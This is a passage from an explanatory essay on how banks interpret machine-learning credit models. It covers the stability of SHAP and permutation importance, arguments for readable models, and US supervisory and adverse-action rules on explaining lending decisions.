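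The model here was a linear regression with interactions, which predicted better than the neural network and random forest in the same test. Borgonovo and colleagues found little distortion in those two models. A random forest has some protection because it averages observed outcomes, so it can't predict −1,000 for a house. It can still rank predictors wrongly, as it did in Hooker and Mentch's simulations.

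Hu and colleagues' own remedy is to shuffle only the part of a predictor that the other predictors can't account for. In the Boston regression, this reduced the importance of a zoning variable from about 220 to 0.72.

### How far to trust SHAP

The two versions of SHAP differ in how they fill in predictors treated as unknown. The interventional version uses values from any loan, even if the resulting combination is impossible. The conditional version uses only loans that match the known values. Consider a loan that is 10 months old with 50 months left. Models A and B both predict 10%, which is 4 points above the average of 6%. Interventional SHAP gives all 4 points to age under model A and all 4 to months left under model B. Conditional SHAP gives 2 points to each predictor under both models, although each model ignores one of them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends using the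 interventional version by default and adding the conditional one when the correlation is built into the variables.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when predictors are correlated, no ranking can at once reflect the fitted model, stay the same after retraining and put every predictor in order, so neither version gives a reviewer all three. The random seed, the number that starts the computer's random choices, may determine whether a bank ends up with something like model A or model B. In the paper's credit example, the top predictor switches between income and the debt-to-income ratio when the lender retrains the model on the same data.

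Caraker and colleagues found unstable SHAP rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. They recommend averaging the SHAP values over at least 25 models, which gives a stable result but leaves interchangeable predictors tied. For a reviewer, a tie is arguably more accurate than ranking one such predictor above another.

A test on credit data was more reassuring about the most important predictors. In *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, Lin and Wang (2025) trained 100 XGBoost models on 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan, changing only the random seed. The credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. Third place varied more: the latest bill ranked third in 56 models and the latest payment in 29. One predictor in the middle of the list had 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st.

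The overall agreement between the 100 rankings was still 0.9775 on Kendall's W, which runs from 0 to 1. The figure is so high partly because many of the 79 predictors were obviously weak and easy to place near the bottom. Lin and Wang ranked the predictors across all accounts, so their results don't show whether the explanation for one customer would change if the model were retrained.

*When Does Shapley-Guided Ensembling Help?* (2026) gives a similar figure for fraud detection, with a W of 0.991 for XGBoost. For an LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, W was only 0.496. But this test compared rankings across 30 samples of cases, not across retrained models, so it doesn't measure the instability that Caraker and colleagues describe.

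Even a stable SHAP value can mislead someone who takes it as advice. If a model has only one predictor, its SHAP value is the prediction minus the average prediction. If the average predicted risk is 4%, an applicant with a predicted risk of 10% gets a SHAP value of 6 percentage points, whether a small increase in the predictor would raise or lower that risk.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. For sufficiently flexible models, no rule based on SHAP values alone is guaranteed to beat random guessing about how the prediction responds to a small change. Linear models are an exception. The proof also assumes that the models can represent functions made of connected straight lines. Neural networks can, but boosted trees produce steps and can only approximate such functions.

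In the experiments with small neural networks, which included a credit approval dataset, SHAP was close to guessing on almost every task. LIME sometimes did much better, probably because the tasks were about small changes. The experiments did not include boosted trees, so it is unclear how badly a bank using XGBoost would be affected.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend answering such questions directly by changing the predictor and running the model again. For one applicant and one predictor, this amounts to drawing an individual curve, which Hu and colleagues had already suggested as a check on partial dependence plots.

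## What counts as an explanation, for statisticians and for bank supervisors

Before describing their tools in *Supervised Machine Learning Techniques*, Hu and colleagues write that in regulated sectors such as banking, someone has to explain a model's results to various stakeholders. But "interpretability" and "explainability" have no agreed meanings. Interpretability often means the ability to put something in terms a person can understand, and what people can understand varies. Explainability means understanding a model's inner workings and describing them to a decision maker. Hu and colleagues think this may be possible for a physical system but is unrealistic for a predictive model fitted to observed data, especially when predictors are correlated or have complex interactions. They also reject the common belief that linear and logistic regression are easy to interpret. In the rest of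 the survey, they mostly use "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably.

### Testing the argument

Banks must explain their models to people who need different kinds of explanation. A rejected applicant wants to know which facts counted against them, while a model reviewer wants to know how predicted losses would change if house prices fell. A tool can work well for one of these purposes and badly for the other.

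The point about regression is also correct. The car-loan data include two versions of the loan-to-value ratio. If two predictors x₁ and x₂ are nearly equal for every loan, then x₁x₂, x₁² and x₂² are nearly equal too, and we can't tell from the data whether risk depends on an interaction or on a curved effect of one predictor. The coefficients of x₁ and x₂ themselves also become unreliable. In a linear regression with two predictors, a correlation of ρ multiplies the variance of each coefficient by 1/(1 − ρ²). At a correlation of 0.9 the standard error is about 2.3 times what it would be without correlation, and at 0.99 it is about seven times, so a coefficient may well have the wrong sign.

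However, an analyst with a regression still knows exactly what the formula does with each applicant's data, even if the formula describes borrowers incorrectly. A random forest fitted to the same data may also describe them incorrectly, and the analyst has to work out what it computes as well. So the argument shows that regression has problems, but not that it is as hard to interpret as a random forest.

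Whether anyone can realistically understand a model's inner workings depends on what "understand" means. A bank has every split of every tree in its XGBoost model, but there are too many to take in. In November 2020, four months after the preprint appeared, Sudjianto and four colleagues published *Unwrapping The Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks*. They showed that a neural network whose units replace negative values with zero is exactly equivalent to a set of linear formulas, each covering one region of the predictors. An analyst can therefore write down the exact formula behind any one prediction. But a network can have many regions, some containing very few cases, so an analyst could have all the formulas and still not understand the model as a whole.

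### Rudin's objection

The distinction that Hu and colleagues set aside is central for Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) reserved "interpretable" for models that people can understand directly, and used "explaining" to mean taking a model that nobody can understand directly and building a second account of it. She argued that this is likely to perpetuate bad practices and could cause serious harm. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the paper in 2019, but it isn't in the survey's reference list.

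Rudin's main argument is that a separate explanation can't be completely faithful to the model. If it matched the model in every case, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. If it agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one case in ten, and a person affected by the decision can't tell whether their case is one of them.

She also denied that readable models have to be less accurate. Breiman had observed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Rudin concluded that if the set of good models is large, it probably includes a readable one. One of her examples was COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. On data from Florida, a list of three if-then rules using only age, sex and number of past offences was about as accurate as COMPAS.

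In *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019), Rudin and David Carlson write that machine learning grew up around tasks such as handwriting recognition and online advertising, where a single error does little harm. For high-stakes decisions, they doubt that a black box is ever necessary, and complain that most people don't even try to build a readable alternative.

The survey's mortgage test doesn't refute Rudin's claim, because the logistic regression that XGBoost beat used far fewer variables. A fair test would compare XGBoost with the best readable model built on the same variables. Rudin's argument also has a gap, because even if a good readable model probably exists, finding it can take a lot of computing and expert work, as she acknowledged.

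The philosopher Alex John London took a different view in a 2019 article, *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and London argued that careful testing can matter more than explanation when knowledge of causes is incomplete. His argument is less persuasive for lending, because banks can't test their models as well as researchers can test a drug in a randomised trial. A bank usually never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and borrowers may take years to default on a mortgage. Banks therefore have more reason to want models that their experts can inspect.

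### Readable approximations and readable models

Hu and colleagues describe both kinds of solution without making Rudin's distinction between them. One solution is SLIM (surrogate locally interpretable model), their alternative to LIME. SLIM uses a tree to group the cases and fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions in each group. Each simple model adds up a separate effect for each predictor, so interactions appear as differences between groups. For example, SLIM might separate borrowers two months behind on payments from those three months behind, and show a different curve for each group.

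SLIM is easier to read than hundreds of trees, but it is still an approximation. Suppose a bank uses XGBoost to decide on 100,000 applications, and SLIM would have made the same decision on 98% of them. For the other 2,000 applicants, an explanation from SLIM would describe a decision the bank didn't make. The bank could avoid this by using SLIM to make the decisions, but they might be less accurate.

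An explainable neural network, or xNN, is meant to be readable from the start. It has the form

f(x) = g₁(β₁ᵀx) + g₂(β₂ᵀx) + … + g_K(β_Kᵀx).

Each βₖᵀx is a weighted sum of the predictors, and each gₖ is a curve. The usual neural network training methods fit both the weights and the curves. An analyst can then read the weights to see what goes into each sum, and plot each curve to see how the prediction changes with that sum. Statisticians have known this form since 1981 as projection pursuit regression.

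In the additive special case, which the survey calls GAMnet, each curve depends on only one predictor:

f(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_P(x_P).

If f is the log-odds, this is logistic regression with curves in place of straight lines. It is very easy to read because each predictor's effect is the same whatever the values of the others. For the same reason, it would miss the survey's clearest finding about car loans, that the month of greatest risk depends on how far behind the borrower already is.

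An xNN can represent interactions, but they may be hard to see. For instance,

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²,

so a network could reproduce a simple product with two U-shaped curves, one of them upside down. Few people looking at those curves would recognise an interaction between x₁ and x₂. A restricted form therefore doesn't guarantee that people will understand the model.

The form of a model can also keep it consistent with what experts know. Hu and colleagues say that a fitted curve may go down where it should only go up, and that most machine learning methods have difficulty preventing this. That was too pessimistic about boosting, since XGBoost already let analysts require that a prediction never fall as a chosen predictor increases.

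### Sudjianto's preference for readable models

Sudjianto soon took a firmer position than the survey. In *Designing Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning Models* (2021), he and Aijun Zhang argued that high-risk users such as banks should generally adopt models that are interpretable by design. They warned that a black box with a separate explanation may be harder to defend to regulators. They also proposed a checklist for judging a model's interpretability, which includes additive effects, few predictors and smooth curves.

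GAMI-Net, one of the designs they reviewed, deals with the main weakness of the additive model by adding terms for selected pairs of predictors. An analyst can plot each of these terms as a coloured map. In the car-loan example, one map could show the risk for every combination of months since the snapshot and months behind.

By 2023 other survey authors had moved in the same direction. Hu, Nair, Sudjianto, Zhang and Chen published *Interpretable Machine Learning based on Functional ANOVA Framework*, which starts with the limitations of post-hoc explanation and then focuses on models made of single-predictor effects and pairwise interactions. They describe researchers in regulated industries as giving up small gains in accuracy for models that people can interpret. This is close to Rudin's advice, though she would question whether they had to give up any accuracy.

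Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues also released PiML, a free toolbox for building and testing readable models. It still includes SHAP, LIME and partial dependence plots, which makes sense because a reviewer may have to examine a model that someone else built.

Readable models don't solve the problem of correlated predictors. In the earlier example of 60-month loans, both models are fully readable, but the bank couldn't tell from reading them which one to trust if it started offering longer loans. On this point, Hu and colleagues' warning about simple models applies to the newer designs too.

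### What supervisors ask

Under SR 11-7, the 2011 guidance on model risk, US banks were to check that a model was conceptually sound. Developers were to document the model's design, theory and logic, and generally support them with published research and sound industry practice. This suits a regression whose terms an economist has chosen, but is harder to apply to XGBoost, where the terms come from fitting the model to data.

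In March 2021 five federal agencies asked banks and the public for information about the use of AI in finance. They defined explainability as how an AI approach uses inputs to produce outputs, and distinguished explaining a model's overall behaviour from explaining one result. This definition is less demanding than a description of a model's inner workings, which Hu and colleagues had considered unrealistic. Most of the tools in their survey would count as attempts to explain a model in the agencies' sense.

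The Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 on 17 April 2026. Under the heading of conceptual soundness, they now accept that evaluating a model's theory may be important in some cases, while "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical in others. This gives banks a way to justify a boosted model that has no theory behind it. The agencies don't specify which measures they mean or express a preference for readable models, so a bank could presumably submit either a SHAP ranking or the curves of an additive model. But they say that a model's inherent risk increases with its complexity, which gives banks some reason to choose a simpler one.

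SR 26-2 covers traditional statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to the random forests, boosted trees and neural networks in the survey. The agencies expect it to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

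The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the same guidance in *Model Risk Management* (2026). It also withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring, and said the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI. An opinion piece in American Banker, *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers must answer many of the questions about AI themselves, particularly those about AI agents.

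The OCC addressed part of that gap on 4 November 2026 with a framework for its examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title follows an executive order that uses "super intelligence" for what earlier documents called artificial intelligence. The framework creates no new expectations for banks, and the OCC describes it as more applicable to generative and agentic AI because the April guidance already covers other models. Explanation is a small part of it. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), explainability is one of many factors a bank may consider when classifying the risk of a use, along with the consequences of a decision and whether the bank can reverse it. The OCC also acknowledges in the framework that complexity and opacity can make an outcome harder to explain.

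This emphasis on consequences differs from the survey's focus on model complexity. The OCC's example is a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. In Energy Risk's *Former regulator urges new approach to AI explainability*, Michael Hsu, a former head of the agency, calls for a similar change for language models, with techniques that focus on decisions instead of academic analysis.

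There is no evidence that the survey shaped any of these rules. The OCC's April bulletin cites only supervisory documents. The consumer bureau's 2022 circular on credit decisions, the official text closest to the survey's subject, cites statutes, regulations, court cases and a Senate report. SR 26-2 resembles the survey's view of theory, probably because both respond to a problem that many banks had faced.

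### Reasons for refusing credit

The law is stricter about individual credit decisions. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant the specific principal reasons or explain how to get them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary (*Comment for 1002.9*), these reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored, even if the applicant can't see why a factor matters. But the lender doesn't have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, it can give "length of residence" as a reason without adding that the period was too short.

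This duty requires the lender to identify the right factors, but not to describe a model's inner workings. For a credit score, the commentary suggests comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average among either people who only just passed or all applicants.

The choice of comparison group can change the main reason given for a denial. Suppose a lender requires 120 points, and an applicant gets 40 for payment history, 20 for length of credit history and 30 for existing debt, a total of 90. People who only just pass average 50, 40 and 32 on these factors, so the applicant's largest shortfall is 20 points, for length of credit history. All applicants average 70, 45 and 40, so compared with them the largest shortfall is 30 points, for payment history. Both methods are acceptable under the commentary, so there may be no single correct main reason even when the model is completely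 readable.

Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, which isn't the case when a model contains interactions. Nair and five colleagues at Wells Fargo addressed this in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022). Like SHAP, their method uses the Shapley value, but it divides up the difference between the rejected applicant's prediction and a chosen reference applicant's prediction, instead of the difference from the average prediction.

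For an additive model, this gives the same result as subtracting the reference applicant's points from the rejected applicant's, factor by factor. It is therefore a natural extension of the commentary's methods and requires only running the model on different combinations of facts. But the lender still has to choose a reference applicant, and some combinations may be unrealistic when predictors are correlated. Nair and his co-authors discuss that problem and also recommend models whose predictions move in a sensible direction. Otherwise, a lender might have to tell someone that a higher income counted against them.

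The CFPB once took a strict view of such methods. Its circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) said that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model is no defence. An endnote described post-hoc explanations as approximations whose accuracy lenders must be able to validate, and warned that this may not be possible for less interpretable models. A second circular, in 2023, added that lenders can't simply choose from the reasons on the CFPB's sample forms if those reasons don't match the real ones.

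The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The withdrawal removed the bureau's explicit warning about approximate explanations, but the underlying duty to give reasons remains. FinRegLab's *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models Factsheet* (2026) still tells lenders that notices must explain the principal reasons specifically and accurately, and advises them to check that an explanation technique is reliable in the setting where they use it. Regulation B changed in April 2026, but none of the three key changes listed in Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) concerns the reasons for a refusal.

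Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the OCC's November framework doesn't address the risk that AI will reject creditworthy people without a clear reason, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026). The framework leaves banks' legal obligations unchanged, so lenders must still give reasons. But a rejected applicant has no practical way to check whether those reasons are the ones the model used. Better Markets has also called for independent audits of lending models, which could check this.
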